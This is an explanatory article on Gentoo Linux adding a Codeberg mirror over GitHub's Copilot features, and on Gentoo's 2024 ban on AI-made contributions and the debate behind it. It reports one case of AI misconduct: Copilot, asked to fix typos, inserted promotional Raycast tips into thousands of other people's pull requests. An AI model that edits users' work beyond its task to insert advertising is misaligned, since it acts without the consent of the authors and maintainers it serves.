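# Gentoo Linux's move from GitHub to Codeberg over Copilot

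## What Gentoo, GitHub, Codeberg and Copilot are, and what Gentoo announced

On 16 February 2026, the Gentoo Linux project opened a copy of its main software repository on Codeberg, a non-profit code-hosting site in Berlin. It invited outsiders to send changes there as an alternative to GitHub, Microsoft's far larger site. Gentoo is a free operating system that volunteers have maintained since 2002. The project made the change because of Copilot, GitHub's family of AI tools for writing and reviewing code.

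The plan had first appeared on 5 January, as a short item in Gentoo's review of the year 2025. The reason given was "Mostly because of the continuous attempts to force Copilot usage for our repositories". In the rest of the sentence, which It's FOSS's *Gentoo Takes the First Step to Ditch Microsoft Copilot-Infested GitHub* reproduces, Gentoo "currently considers and plans" to migrate "our repository mirrors and pull request contributions" to Codeberg. This commits the project to fairly little, since "considers and plans" leaves unclear whether Gentoo had decided to move, and the sentence contains no date. Such decisions belong to the Gentoo Council, seven developers whom the others elect each year.

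The February wording is also modest. *Too much Copilot*, a German news report from heise in English translation, gives it as "part of a gradual migration away from GitHub". But the report also quotes Gentoo's January slogan, "Goodbye Github, welcome Codeberg", which sounds much more final than either announcement was.

### Repositories, forges and forks

Programmers keep a project's files in a version control system, which records each change and lets a team return to an earlier state. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, wrote git, the most widely used version control system. A git repository contains a project's files and their full history, and anyone with access can copy all of it to another machine. Each recorded change is called a commit.

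Technically, all copies of a git repository are equal. One is the primary repository only because the project's developers agree that a change becomes part of the project once it is there. A mirror is a copy on another server. When developers add a commit to the primary repository, a program pushes it to the mirror. The program does not copy commits in the other direction, so a commit that somebody makes only on the mirror does not become part of the project.

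Git has no built-in place to discuss changes, so projects use a forge, a website that hosts git repositories and adds tools for review, discussion and automated tests. GitHub and Codeberg are both forges. Someone without write access to a project's repository usually starts by making a fork, a personal copy on the same forge. They commit their change to the fork, then open a pull request to ask the project's developers to review the change and accept or reject it.

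Gentoo is an old project, so a fork, or copy, of its main repository is large, even when a contributor only wants to edit a few lines. *fork-gentoo*, a copy belonging to the GitHub user arran4, contains 1,047,030 commits, and GitHub counts roughly 2,200 forks of the main repository in all. On Codeberg, Gentoo has set up a way to open pull requests without a fork.

### Ebuilds, and why Gentoo keeps them together

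A Linux distribution is a complete operating system that a group of people assemble from the Linux kernel and thousands of separately written programs. Most distributions compile those programs themselves and send users the finished files. Gentoo mainly sends instructions, and the user's own computer fetches the source code and compiles it with the options that the user has chosen. (Gentoo does offer ready-built packages as well, 89 gigabytes of them for standard 64-bit PCs.)

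An ebuild is a short script that contains these instructions for one version of one program. Gentoo's developer manual specifies that ebuilds are written in bash, a common Linux command language. Each ebuild gives the program's name, version and licence and the address of its source code. It also lists the other packages needed to compile or run the program and contains the commands to configure, compile, test and install it.

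If a user asks for a photo editor, Portage, Gentoo's package manager, finds the newest suitable ebuild and reads its list of dependencies. It then does the same for each dependency until it has a complete list of what to build and in which order. Gentoo users turn optional features of programs on and off with settings called USE flags. The dependencies vary with these flags, so two people who ask for the same editor may compile different sets of packages.

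Portage therefore has to do this calculation on the user's machine, with that user's settings, and the ebuilds it will need can't be determined beforehand. The simplest solution is to give every machine all of them. The Gentoo Wiki's page on ebuild repositories, *ebuild 仓库*, describes how Portage copies the whole collection into a local folder and updates it whenever the user asks. The page recommends updating daily or weekly, but no more than once a day, to limit the load on the servers.

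The same repository contains code that many ebuilds share and profiles, which set the defaults for a whole system. A developer who changes a widely used library or a piece of shared code can break hundreds of other packages. Because everything is in one place, the developer can fix the dependent ebuilds at the same time, and automated tests can check the whole collection. Users can add other ebuild repositories, including GURU, an official one that users largely maintain themselves. In the main repository, though, Gentoo's developers have written or reviewed everything, including changes from outside contributors.

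LWN's *Gentoo looks back on 2025* (2026) repeats figures from Gentoo's own review of the year. The main repository had 31,663 ebuilds for 19,174 packages. There are more ebuilds than packages because Gentoo often keeps several versions of a program side by side. The repository received 112,927 commits in 2025 (about 310 a day), down from 123,942 in 2024. Of the 2025 commits, 9,396, or a little over 8 percent, came from 377 outside authors, an average of 25 each.

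A contribution mirror is for these outside authors, who can't write to Gentoo's primary repository and have to put their changes somewhere a developer will see them and can test them. Gentoo developers can write to the repository directly, so they never need to use a forge.

### GitHub, Copilot and Codeberg

GitHub is the largest host of git repositories, and Microsoft has owned it since 2018. *Git with the times* (Dolezal, 2026) cites GitHub's own figures of 1.4 billion commits a month in April 2026 and 2.9 billion a month by August. At the August rate, GitHub receives as many commits in under two minutes as Gentoo made in all of 2025, so Gentoo's departure would barely reduce GitHub's volume. GitHub appealed to Gentoo because so many programmers already had accounts there and knew how it worked.

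GitHub and OpenAI developed Copilot, which began in 2021 as a tool for completing lines of code as a programmer typed. It runs on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and users can now choose among models from several companies. GitHub has since extended the name to much more than code completion. FOSS Force's *Gentoo Starts Exit from GitHub’s Microsoft and Copilot‑Infested Walled Garden* lists chat and "agentic workflow capabilities", meaning that a user can give Copilot a task and it will work through the steps on its own, up to and including a draft pull request. Copilot can therefore matter to a project whose own developers never use it, because part of it now operates on the forge, where the project receives contributions from strangers.

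Codeberg is also a forge and offers much the same everyday tools as GitHub, but it is run by Codeberg e.V., a non-profit membership association founded in Berlin in 2018. The site runs on Forgejo, free software that anyone may inspect, change or install on their own server. Forgejo's developers do their work on Codeberg.

### What moves and what stays

Gentoo's primary repository is on gitweb.gentoo.org, a server the project runs itself. Its bug tracker also has its own Gentoo address. The January plan covered only the mirrors and the pull requests that come in through them, not the primary repository or the bug tracker.

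That difference mattered in June 2018, when an intruder broke into Gentoo's GitHub account. According to Gentoo's *Project:Infrastructure/Incident reports/2018-06-28 Github* (2018), the intruder obtained an administrator's password, apparently by working it out from one the administrator had used on another site. The intruder removed Gentoo's developers from the account, then edited every ebuild in the mirror to begin with a command to delete all files. That evening Warner (2018), in *Gentoo Github Organization hacked*, told users that the master repository was on Gentoo's own infrastructure and that GitHub was "only a mirror for it". The malicious commits never reached the master repository.

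Gentoo could not use GitHub for about five days. Its developers made more than 700 commits in that time, and most could work as usual, but outside contributors could not. The incident report singles out the Proxy Maintainers project, in which people without developer status maintain packages and a developer commits their changes. Many of these maintainers submitted their work through GitHub. Automated tests of pull requests also stopped. All past pull requests were closed and disconnected from their original commits. GitHub could not repair them, so contributors had to open new ones.

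Gentoo could therefore run without the GitHub mirror, though some contributors relied on it heavily. Gentoo described the mirror on the bug tracker at the time as "a convenience for outside contributions", and according to the incident report, Gentoo mirrored to GitHub to "be where the contributors are". Everything on GitHub was a copy except a repository for systemd, a program that starts and manages services on many Linux systems. That repository existed only on GitHub, which Gentoo listed among the things that had gone badly.

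The 2018 episode also gives a fair idea of what a change of forge can and cannot affect. Gentoo users should notice nothing, since their machines fetch ebuilds from Gentoo's own network of servers by default. Developers can keep committing as before. The change affects outside contributors, who need an account on another site and have to learn a somewhat different procedure.

Gentoo can treat a forge as replaceable because it runs its own servers, and it depends on donations to do so. Hall (2026), in *Gentoo Is Looking for Infrastructure Sponsors*, reported in October that several long-standing sponsors had dropped out during the year and that Gentoo was asking for rack space, servers and money. The most pressing need for rack space was outside the United States.

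In February 2026, Gentoo added a Codeberg mirror of its main repository and began accepting contributions there, while still accepting them through GitHub. "Gentoo leaves GitHub" is therefore too strong a description. heise's headline said Gentoo "switches from GitHub to Codeberg", although the article's last paragraph explains that the new Codeberg presence and the old GitHub one are both mirrors and that both still exist. Eight months later, Hall also wrote that Gentoo had announced in February that it was leaving. In July, Gentoo's GitHub page still listed the ebuild repository, Portage and GURU, each labelled "MIRROR", and in November Linuxiac's *Codeberg Domain Suspended by NameSilo, Disrupting Open-Source Projects* (2026) described the project as still working to get off GitHub.

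Contributors started using Codeberg quickly. By April, the *Pull Requests* page on Gentoo's package website was inviting people to contribute through Codeberg. On 4 April, less than seven weeks after the mirror opened, someone opened pull request number 516 there. Forgejo numbers pull requests and issues in a single series, so there may have been fewer than 516 pull requests.

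## How Copilot appears in repositories hosted on GitHub

On 5 January 2026, Gentoo complained of "continuous attempts to force Copilot usage", but it never listed them. GitHub's dated changelog of new features indicates much of what a project on the site would have encountered by then. Two of the clearest cases of GitHub adding Copilot where nobody had asked for it date from March and July 2026, too late to be what Gentoo meant.

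People use Copilot to draft bug reports and to write and review pull requests. GitHub also promotes it with buttons and prompts around the site. A project can largely keep Copilot from writing or reviewing code in its own repository, but each user has to hide the buttons themselves. GitHub has announced no setting that blocks bug reports drafted with Copilot while allowing others.

### Bug reports drafted with Copilot

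An issue is a bug report, request or task posted on a project's page on a forge. On 19 May 2025, GitHub began a public preview of a feature that uses Copilot to write issues (GitHub, 2025). A user with a Copilot licence opens the chat window, types "Create me an issue for…" and describes the problem, or uploads a screenshot with a few words of context. Copilot suggests one of the project's templates and fills in the form. It can draft several issues at once. The user must click "Create" to post an issue, but can do so without reading the draft carefully.

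The people who maintain a project may not be able to tell Copilot-generated issues from any others. Gooding (2025), in *Open Source Maintainers Demand Ability to Block Copilot-Generated Issues and PRs*, reported that GitHub did not reliably mark these issues as Copilot's, either on its web pages or in the data it supplies to other programs. Maintainers therefore could not rely on a script to filter them out.

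A project that doesn't want issues started in Copilot can turn off its issue tracker. Since 29 June 2026, administrators have also been able to keep the tracker on but accept issues only from people with write access (GitHub, 2026). This restriction covers issues started in Copilot, but it also blocks handwritten reports of real bugs from anyone without write access.

The user chose to open the chat, so "force" is the wrong word for what happens to them. It describes the maintainers' situation more accurately, since GitHub gave them no say in whether their project would receive such issues. Gentoo probably suffered little from this feature, because it runs its own bug tracker.

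### Reviews by Copilot

Each pull request page on GitHub has a sidebar for choosing reviewers, with a "Request" button beside Copilot's name. A review usually takes less than 30 seconds, according to GitHub's instructions. Copilot's comments then appear among those of human reviewers, often with a suggested change that somebody can apply in a few clicks. People can reply to the comments, but Copilot does not receive the replies. If someone asks for another review, Copilot may repeat comments already marked as resolved.

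By default, Copilot reviews a pull request only if somebody asks it to. A repository's owner can turn on automatic reviews for pull requests from anyone with access to Copilot, and an organization's owner can do the same for many repositories at once. Administrators have found this easier since September 2025, when automatic review became a rule they could adopt separately from any conditions on accepting changes, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2025). Users with a paid plan can also turn on automatic reviews for every pull request they create. Either the user's setting or the repository's rule is enough to start a review.

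The user's setting may be relevant to Gentoo's complaint because it lets a contributor who pays for Copilot send a pull request to someone else's project and have Copilot review it automatically, even if nobody at the project requested a review. By default, contributors can also use their own licences to request a review manually. A project can now prevent both with a setting called "Only allow Copilot code review to be triggered by authorized users". GitHub's documentation does not give a date for this setting, so it is unclear whether Gentoo could have used it before January 2026.

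By then, GitHub had met the same demand from bigger customers. In August 2025 it let enterprises, the accounts companies use to manage their work on the site, block Copilot reviews in all their repositories. The block applies even to people with individual Copilot licences, according to a GitHub announcement also titled *Copilot code review* (2025).

On 17 December 2025, less than three weeks before Gentoo's complaint, GitHub (2025) announced that organizations could extend Copilot reviews to contributors without a licence. An organization has to opt in and pay for these reviews, so Gentoo would not have received them without its consent.

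GitHub estimates that a Copilot review uses between 25 cents and 5 dollars' worth of credits at the default level, and between 5 cents and a dollar's worth at a lighter level. If a repository requests reviews automatically, GitHub by default counts the credits against the author of the pull request, who may not have wanted the review.

The word "force" best fits an episode that began on 20 July 2026, when GitHub released Code Quality, a tool that checks code for reliability and ease of maintenance. When an administrator switched it on, GitHub also created a rule that requested a Copilot review of every pull request to the repository's main branch, including drafts, and another review after each new push. On 7 August, GitHub (2026) switched these settings off, explaining, "You told us that adding a reviewer should be your choice".

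Administrators who had asked for one tool also received a second, which used up paid credits. The reversal applied to organizations on GitHub's paid Team and Enterprise Cloud plans. The episode lasted 18 days and began five months after Gentoo started accepting contributions on Codeberg.

GitHub has otherwise tended to add controls along with new powers. In June, GitHub (2026) let repository administrators list files that Copilot may not use in a review. In September, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), every review began to include a verdict on whether the change was ready to approve. The verdict has no formal effect unless administrators allow it. If they do, Copilot's approval can satisfy a project's rule that changes must be approved before they are merged. GitHub still advises users in its documentation to check Copilot's feedback and add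 a human review.

### The agent that writes pull requests

The coding agent, which GitHub now calls the cloud agent, went into public preview on the same day as Copilot-drafted issues. A user assigns it an issue or describes a task. It then works on the code without supervision, opens a draft pull request and revises it when people comment. The agent is on by default for individuals with a paid plan, but companies on business plans need an administrator to enable it.

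According to the same documentation, the agent is available in every repository on GitHub unless someone has disabled it there, with an exception for certain company-managed accounts. Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com* explains that the agent responds only to users with write access, so a stranger could not set it to work on Gentoo's repository. Automated workflows on the agent's pull requests also don't run until someone with write access approves them. GitHub has since added a way to run the agent automatically, on a schedule or in response to events, but not in public repositories.

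The owners of any GitHub organization can also block the agent from the organization's repositories, even if it has never had a Copilot plan. Gentoo could therefore have kept the agent out of its mirror by changing one setting, and even without that change, only people with write access could have used it there. It is hard to say that GitHub forced the agent on Gentoo, but projects can fairly complain that GitHub made it available first and left them to find the setting that blocks it.

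### Buttons, prompts and product tips

In May 2025, GitHub's page for writing a new issue included the prompt "Save time by creating issues with Copilot" and a link to get started. GitHub was inviting visitors to use Copilot just as they were about to write to a project, even if its maintainers didn't want issues created that way. Slashdot noted that the prompt later disappeared.

Other Copilot buttons stayed in GitHub's interface. In June 2026, a developer with no intention of using Copilot complained that it was "all over the UI" and that GitHub sent a monthly email announcing that access had been renewed. The complaint appears in *Disabling GitHub Copilot in 6 simple steps and 6 weeks waiting* (2026), a sarcastic guide to removing Copilot. The developer had been hiding the buttons with an ad blocker, then learned that GitHub's support staff could disable Copilot for an account on request.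 This took six weeks and several reminders, and the developer had to confirm, weeks after first asking, that the request still stood. The post adds that others seemed to have had less luck.

GitHub's documentation describes a "Show Copilot" option in account settings that lets users of the free plan turn off every Copilot feature on the site. But in *Documentation on fully disabling Co-pilot in Github is deprecated*, heidi-holappa reported following the instructions and finding no such option. GitHub deliberately omits it for people whose employer supplies their licence, which may explain some of these reports. At least some users did have the option. One complained in the discussion thread *How do I disable Copilot?* that the website and the mobile app showed opposite settings, and that switching the control off turned Copilot on.

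Even a switch that works hides Copilot for only one account, so a Gentoo developer can't use it to hide Copilot from a newcomer who opens Gentoo's repository. These prompts and buttons, together with the Copilot reviews that outsiders bring along, seem the most likely source of Gentoo's complaint among everything GitHub had added by January 2026, though this is a guess. Nobody had to click the buttons, but "force" is a fair word if it means that GitHub put Copilot in front of people who had not asked for it and made it tedious to remove.

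Almost three months after Gentoo's complaint, Copilot wrote promotional text into people's pull requests. On 30 March 2026, heise online reported, the developer Zach Manson published a screenshot of a pull request in which Copilot was supposed to correct typos. It had also added a tip recommending the productivity program Raycast for starting more Copilot tasks. Manson had not known that Copilot could edit other people's descriptions and comments. Such tips appeared both in pull requests that Copilot had created and in ones it had only edited. TechSpot reported more than 11,000 pull requests with nearly identical messages.

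GitHub removed the tips from pull requests within hours of the complaints. In a statement published by Windows Latest (2026), Microsoft blamed a "programming logic issue" that had made a tip appear in the wrong place. The explanation is plausible because six days earlier, GitHub had announced that people could mention Copilot in an existing pull request and have it make changes there. Before that, Copilot had opened a separate pull request on top of the existing one, so a tip it had been putting in its own pull requests could have turned up in other people's. Still, no maintainer or author had agreed to carry advertising, and no setting let them refuse it in advance.

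### GitHub's case for building Copilot in

GitHub mostly defends these features by saying they save time. It introduced issue drafting as a way to spend less effort documenting problems and more solving them. It made a similar case for reviews, arguing that all of a team's pull requests can benefit from one even if not every contributor needs a full licence.

Many people use Copilot's code reviews. Morph's *GitHub Copilot Code Review* (2026), a guide from a company in the same market, reports more than 60 million of them by March 2026, or roughly one in five code reviews on GitHub. So high a total would be unlikely if hardly anyone wanted the feature. However, it includes automatic reviews as well as requested ones, so it is weak evidence of how many pull request authors or maintainers were glad to have one.

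A better argument for GitHub is that removing Copilot would not spare maintainers from AI-written contributions, because anyone can copy text or code from another chatbot and submit it by hand. In February 2026, GitHub (2026) described the problem as one of volume and compared it to the "Eternal September" of Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. Regular users had taught the customs to new students who arrived each September, until commercial internet providers began bringing in newcomers all year round. GitHub wrote that the effort of contributing to open source had long worked as a rough filter, and that contributing now took less effort.

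This diagnosis is reasonable, but it applies to GitHub's own product. Nine months earlier, GitHub had advertised a tool that turns a screenshot into a bug report and drafts several issues at once. The tool was meant to reduce the effort of filing issues, and maintainers told GitHub at the time what they expected to happen.

### Maintainers' requests and GitHub's answers

Within a day of the May 2025 announcements, the software developer Andi McClure posted a request on GitHub's feedback forum, "Allow us to block Copilot-generated issues (and PRs) from our own repositories". Gooding reported that it drew more than 500 upvotes in less than a day. McClure wanted a checkbox to block GitHub's built-in Copilot tools in one repository or all of an account's repositories. She argued that a machine-written issue wastes the submitter's time as well as the maintainer's, because she would close it unanswered.

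The simplest remedy would have been to block Copilot's accounts, as GitHub already allowed for other users, but attempts to do so appeared to have no effect. McClure objected even more strongly to the missing labels. She wrote that GitHub was supplying a tool that broke her projects' rules and then hiding the evidence she needed to enforce them. If nothing changed, she said, she might close issues and pull requests on GitHub and move to a site such as Codeberg. Another participant, Mikuláš Hrdlička, pointed out that low-effort AI-written issues were already wearing maintainers out before GitHub built in a tool for producing them.

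GitHub's main response came almost nine months later, on 13 February 2026, when it added two settings for pull requests (GitHub, 2026). Both apply to all contributions, whether or not anyone used AI. A project can turn pull requests off, which removes the tab and hides existing pull requests. Or it can keep the tab visible and let only collaborators, who have write access, open new pull requests, while everyone can still read and comment.

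In *New release*, a forum post about the change, GitHub said it had always assumed that a public repository should take pull requests from anyone, but that many projects don't work that way. Some publish code without wanting help with it, and mirrors often have no use for pull requests. Maintainers had long asked for finer control, and GitHub said the need had become more urgent "as the nature of contributions has evolved".

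In the replies, one user was delighted with the change. Another called it hostile to open source because it would keep newcomers out, and wanted GitHub to detect pull requests from AI agents and let owners block only those. A third asked for a list of approved contributors who wouldn't need write access. For projects with more specific rules, GitHub suggested Agentic Workflows, an experimental system in which AI agents check contributions against the project's policy. This is an odd recommendation for a project that wants less AI in its repository, and the system also takes some technical work to set up and costs money to run.

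Gentoo opened its Codeberg mirror three days after this announcement, and neither setting would have solved its problem. Restricting pull requests to collaborators would have excluded the outside contributors the GitHub mirror was for. Turning pull requests off would have excluded them too, and would have hidden years of review discussions. Turning them off makes more sense later, if Gentoo stops taking contributions on GitHub but wants to keep a read-only copy there.

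GitHub's *Maintainer Month Update* described the problem as "AI Slop at Scale" and acknowledged that its existing tools weren't built for so many poor contributions. Visual Studio Magazine (2026) lists two additions from June: a limit on the number of pull requests that outsiders can have open, and the restriction on new issues. These additions, the setting for authorized reviewers and the agent's opt-out give a project far more control than McClure had in May 2025. GitHub has still not announced the single checkbox she asked for. The controls for incoming issues and pull requests depend on who sends them, not on whether the sender used Copilot.

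### A contribution made with Copilot, step by step

Suppose someone outside Gentoo has a paid individual Copilot plan and wants to add an ebuild for a new version of a program to Gentoo's collection. Gentoo bans contributions made with AI. The contributor forks the repository on GitHub, which gives them ownership of the fork and write access to it, so they can instruct the coding agent there. Gentoo may have opted its own repository out of the agent, but GitHub lets the owner of a personal repository decide whether to do so. The agent then prepares the ebuild in the fork as instructed.

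Gentoo can first intervene when the contributor tries to open a pull request from the fork to Gentoo's mirror. If the mirror accepts pull requests only from collaborators, or accepts none, the attempt fails whether or not Copilot wrote the code. If Gentoo limits how many pull requests a contributor can have open, the attempt succeeds unless the contributor has already reached the limit. If Gentoo allows pull requests from everyone, the attempt succeeds.

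The contributor might now also request a Copilot review. Gentoo can prevent this with the setting for authorized users, which removes Copilot from the contributor's list of possible reviewers. The setting doesn't affect the ebuild, which Copilot has already written.

A Gentoo developer then reads the change. If the commits still name Copilot as an author, the developer can close the pull request immediately. But the contributor may have copied the agent's work into their own commit, or used Copilot in an editor on their own computer instead of the agent. In either case, the pull request may look ordinary.

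If a project's issue tracker on GitHub is open to outsiders, a user only has to describe a bug to Copilot and click "Create" to file a report. The maintainer can delete the report or block the user, but first has to read it and suspect something is wrong.

An AI-written ebuild could reach Gentoo through Codeberg as easily as through GitHub. Codeberg has no Copilot button, but git can push a file to any forge, whoever or whatever wrote it. A project that wants no AI-written code therefore has to rely on its own rule and its developers' judgement when they review changes.

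## Gentoo's ban on contributions made with AI

Gentoo banned contributions made with AI almost two years before it complained about Copilot. Michał Górny, a Gentoo developer and Council member, wrote the rule. *RFC* (Górny, 2024), a request for comments he posted to the developers' mailing list in February 2024, proposed banning the use of ChatGPT, Copilot or similar tools to produce anything for the project. His reasons were the unclear copyright status of the tools' output, its quality, and the conduct of the companies behind the tools.

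Most replies supported him, several in a single line, but the Council was not ready to vote at its March meeting. According to the Gentoo Council (2024) summary, members had no specific motion in front of them and did not agree enough to settle on one, so they sent the question back to the list. Górny posted a two-sentence motion on 21 March, after consulting another developer, Arthur Zamarin. The Council passed it on 14 April by six votes to none (Gentoo Council, 2024). The seventh member, Andreas Hüttel, was absent but had already backed the idea on the list.

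### What the ban covers

Two days later, Górny (2024) announced the policy in *AI policy approved*. The policy bars people from submitting "any content that has been created with the assistance of Natural Language Processing artificial ...". The Council can revisit the ban if someone makes a case for a tool "that does not pose copyright, ethical and quality concerns".

"Content" covers more than code. Górny's first proposal listed ebuilds, documentation, messages and bug reports. "Assistance" is also broad. Someone who asks a chatbot for a first draft and rewrites most of it breaks the rule, as does someone who pastes the draft in unread. Telling the reviewer that AI was used doesn't exempt the contribution.

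The term for the tools, "natural language processing", is less apt. It refers to the branch of computing that deals with human language, so it includes translation software, which few people had in mind. In the email with the motion, Górny explained that it covered all GPTs, the family of models behind ChatGPT and Copilot, but did not block "more specific uses of machine learning". The Council recorded this explanation in its minutes as a side remark, so it helps interpret the rule but is not part of it.

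The ban doesn't apply to the programs that Gentoo packages. Górny limited his proposal to Gentoo's "original" content because the project can do little about how other people write their software. heise's *Gentoo Linux bans AI code* reported that an early clarification on Gentoo's wiki exempted both AI software and outside programs developed with AI. A person may therefore write an ebuild for an AI coding tool, but may not use the tool to write it.

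This exemption is large because a short ebuild may install a program with millions of lines of code. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reported in October that Linux kernel developers no longer had to disclose their use of LLMs. Every Gentoo system runs on that kernel. Gloor (2026), in *Which Linux distros have banned AI code?*, therefore warns readers that they can't avoid AI-written code on any Linux distribution.

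The wording has not changed. Gloor rechecked the list on 30 November 2026 and still quoted Gentoo's 2024 text. The Gentoo Council's agendas for July 2025 (Gentoo Council, 2025) and March 2026 (Gentoo Council, 2026) had no item on the policy. This may be partly because five of the six people who voted for the ban were at the March 2026 meeting, as was Hüttel. The seventh attendee, Robin Johnson, had argued in 2024 for a temporary ban instead.

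### Copyright

Górny's copyright argument starts from the fact that companies train LLMs on huge collections of text and code, much of it under copyright. Even free licences usually require anyone who reuses the code to keep the author's name and the licence terms, but a model doesn't list the works behind its output. Gentoo requires contributors to certify that they have the right to submit their work under its licence. Kenton Groombridge, another developer, concluded that contributors using some of these tools can hardly verify what they are certifying.

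Rich Freeman replied that the certificate made a ban redundant, and suggested publicizing the existing rule again. He was right that the ban adds little to a contributor's legal duties. Ulrich Mueller defended the ban as a "much needed" clarification for the many people who would never copy a stranger's file but don't think of a chatbot's answer as somebody else's work.

A more serious objection is that the argument would also apply to human programmers, who are not asked to list every program they have read. In Debian's later debate on the same question, *GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026), one participant complained that LLMs were being held to a much higher standard than people, since students also learn from code they don't own. Eli Schwartz had already answered a similar point in Gentoo's thread, arguing that somebody who reads about a topic and then writes their own code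 has not made a derivative work, but that a model may reproduce other people's ebuilds, published under unknown licences.

Part of this dispute is about how often models do that, and ebuilds are a hard case because the format dictates most of the lines. Two people who package the same program independently will write much the same thing, which leaves little for a copyright holder to claim but also makes copying hard to spot. Freeman thought Gentoo's main risk was being drawn into a public quarrel or a lawsuit over boilerplate, which might not be worth the trouble even if Gentoo won.

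Johnson feared the opposite problem, that enough unmarked AI-generated material could weaken the copyright in a larger work that contained it. The US Copyright Office would not register AI-generated works. Weaker copyright would matter to Gentoo because a free licence relies on copyright, and nobody can enforce the licence on code that has no owner.

The law was still unsettled in 2026. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) describes a dispute over chardet, a Python module that detects how text is encoded. Its maintainer, Dan Blanchard, had an LLM rewrite it and then replaced its licence, which required modified versions to stay free, with a much looser one. Programmers were still arguing about whether an LLM rewrite could remove the old conditions. *The pinnacle of enshittification, or Large Language Models* (mgorny, 2026), a blog post by Górny, cites the case as an example of using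 a model to strip out an author's name. Caution still seems reasonable for a project with no legal department, although the certificate of origin would justify much of it without a ban.

### Quality

In 2024, Górny conceded that LLMs could be a good help to someone careful enough. But he objected that they produced plausible nonsense and that Gentoo could not rely on every contributor to know the risks.

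Zamarin had tested this by trying to teach an LLM to write ebuilds, using a prompt that grew enormous as he added documentation and shared code. For Python packages, the model eventually produced something about as good as the blank template that Gentoo developers already had. For programs that used other build systems or languages, including Go and Rust, he "always got garbage". The model named the right licence about 60 percent of the time. It also invented a processor architecture called "intel80386" and its own syntax for dependencies.

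This description of coding models is out of date. By late 2026, coding agents regularly complete work that would take an experienced programmer a whole day, and an ebuild is a much smaller job. An agent can also run Gentoo's own checking tools, read the errors and try again, and those tools would catch an invented architecture at once. Johnson had suggested in March 2024 that the best models could probably already write ebuilds with fewer rule violations than most contributors, especially with automated checks to correct them. That seemed to conflict with Zamarin's results at the time, but it is easy to believe now. When simonpure's post *Gentoo AI Policy* brought the rule to the programmers' forum Hacker News in 2025, one objection was that coding models had changed sharply soon after the vote. Zamarin had said that Gentoo might reopen the discussion once somebody had a prompt that worked.

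However, Górny's argument also depended on the claim that reviewers can't tell whether a contributor used a model carefully. Better models don't fix this and probably make it worse. An ebuild in correct Gentoo style used to suggest that its author had read the manual and tried the package. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, reported the same change in the Rust programming language project, where polished work no longer shows effort or understanding. Nelson added that an existing shortage of reviewers had worsened because code had become easier to write.

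The errors that remain are also the ones a quick look will miss. For example, an ebuild can omit a library that the program needs and still build on the contributor's machine because the library is already installed there. It then fails for users who don't have it. Careful contributors test for this on a clean system, whether or not they use a model, but an untested ebuild can look the same as a tested one.

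Gentoo's wiki emphasizes this burden more than Górny's first email did. *Gentoo AI Policy* (2025), a copy of the Hacker News discussion, quotes the wiki's objection to the "unfair human effort" of finding mistakes that AI has introduced. For example, one participant in that discussion had been using AI to contribute to LLVM, a large compiler project with a liberal policy on AI, and called the resulting code terrible. Their latest pull request had more than 100 comments.

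But reviewers have to look for missing libraries in handwritten ebuilds too. Freeman held that contributors are responsible for what they submit, and that pasting from an AI is no different from pasting from a random website. If a good model makes fewer mistakes than a beginner, even its careless users may take up less of reviewers' time than honest beginners do. The relevant measure is the hours of review per accepted ebuild, with and without AI, and nobody in the 2024 debate had figures for it. Without them, the reviewing problem is a good reason to require contributors to test and understand their work, but a weaker reason to turn away those who already do.

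### Ethics

Górny's third reason for the ban was that AI companies disregard copyright and people, waste energy, give employers an excuse for layoffs, and help fill the internet with spam and scams. He assumed, without saying so, that a project shouldn't accept work made with tools whose production it considers wrong. He also thought it would be good for Gentoo to be able to say it was "made by real people".

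Freeman wanted Gentoo to take no position. He argued that its Social Contract, which sets out the project's commitments, already stated its ethics, and that a community that drops a tenth of its members over each disagreement eventually has nobody left. "We can't make every hill the one to die on," he wrote. Marek Szuba agreed with Górny about the companies but advised against using ethics as a reason, given that Gentoo had not condemned the Russian invasion of Ukraine.

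The complaint about energy use drew the sharpest reply. A participant called Duncan argued that compiling programs on every user's machine also wastes energy, so Gentoo was badly placed to criticise others. Górny asked for numbers comparing Gentoo with the data centres that train LLMs, and Duncan had none. Schwartz noted that Gentoo now offered ready-built packages, and that writing ebuilds had never required an LLM.

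Johnson, who disclosed that he worked for a company that rents out processors for AI, cited Facebook's figure of 2,638 megawatt-hours for developing all four sizes of its LLaMA model. He calculated that about 118 average people use that much energy in a year. The comparison makes training sound modest, but it covers only one early family of models and excludes the electricity people later use to run them.

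Górny's 2026 essay makes a better argument than the one about energy use, because it concerns harm to Gentoo itself. Programs that collect training data for LLM companies have been running search after search on the project's bug tracker, ignoring its published rules for automated visitors. This strains the server, and people who want to report a bug have to wait or get past the defences against these programs.

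This is the only one of the three grounds that better models can't weaken, and they will strengthen it if they put more people out of work. A ban at Gentoo costs AI companies almost nothing, so it makes sense as a refusal to take part but not as a way to change their behaviour. Freeman and Górny never settled whether a volunteer project should refuse on behalf of members who disagree, which is a question more about Gentoo than about AI.

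### Arguments over exceptions

Several developers who supported the ban, or at least its aims, worried about who else it would affect. Oskari Pirhonen asked about people with weak English who use ChatGPT to write documentation and label it as AI-generated. Górny answered that writing the text from scratch would be less work than sorting out the model's output, and that such a contributor might not be able to tell whether the output made sense. Mueller asked about the translation service DeepL, which the motion forbids if read literally, and saw little copyright risk in it. Górny suspected that its makers had trained it on copyrighted translations too.

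Matt Jolly gave the most personal objection. He was recovering from a repetitive strain injury and did not know whether he would ever type as he used to. Using a model to fill in routine code would save his limited typing for other work, so a ban would reduce what he could do for Gentoo. Schwartz dismissed this as an appeal to emotion and argued that assistive technology should do the typing without also supplying the content. Sam James, a Council member, took Jolly's objection more seriously. He said he could accept models that polished commit messages, or whose suggestions came only from free software. He did not know how to write a rule that allowed only those uses, and he later voted for the motion, which did not include these exceptions.

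The day after the vote, Jérôme Carretero proposed extending the rule to all automatically generated content, since a simple script can also flood a project with rubbish, but permitting such content under certain conditions. The generating program would have to be free software, and so would any data used to train it, with every part traceable. Repeating the training would have to produce exactly the same model. A person would have to review the output, take responsibility for it and label it with the name of the tool. Carretero also wanted a person to approve automated bug reports.

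The Council did not adopt this test, although it is clearer and fairer than the Council's own because it applies the same standard to a crude script and an LLM. It would still exclude Copilot and ChatGPT, whose makers don't publish their training data.

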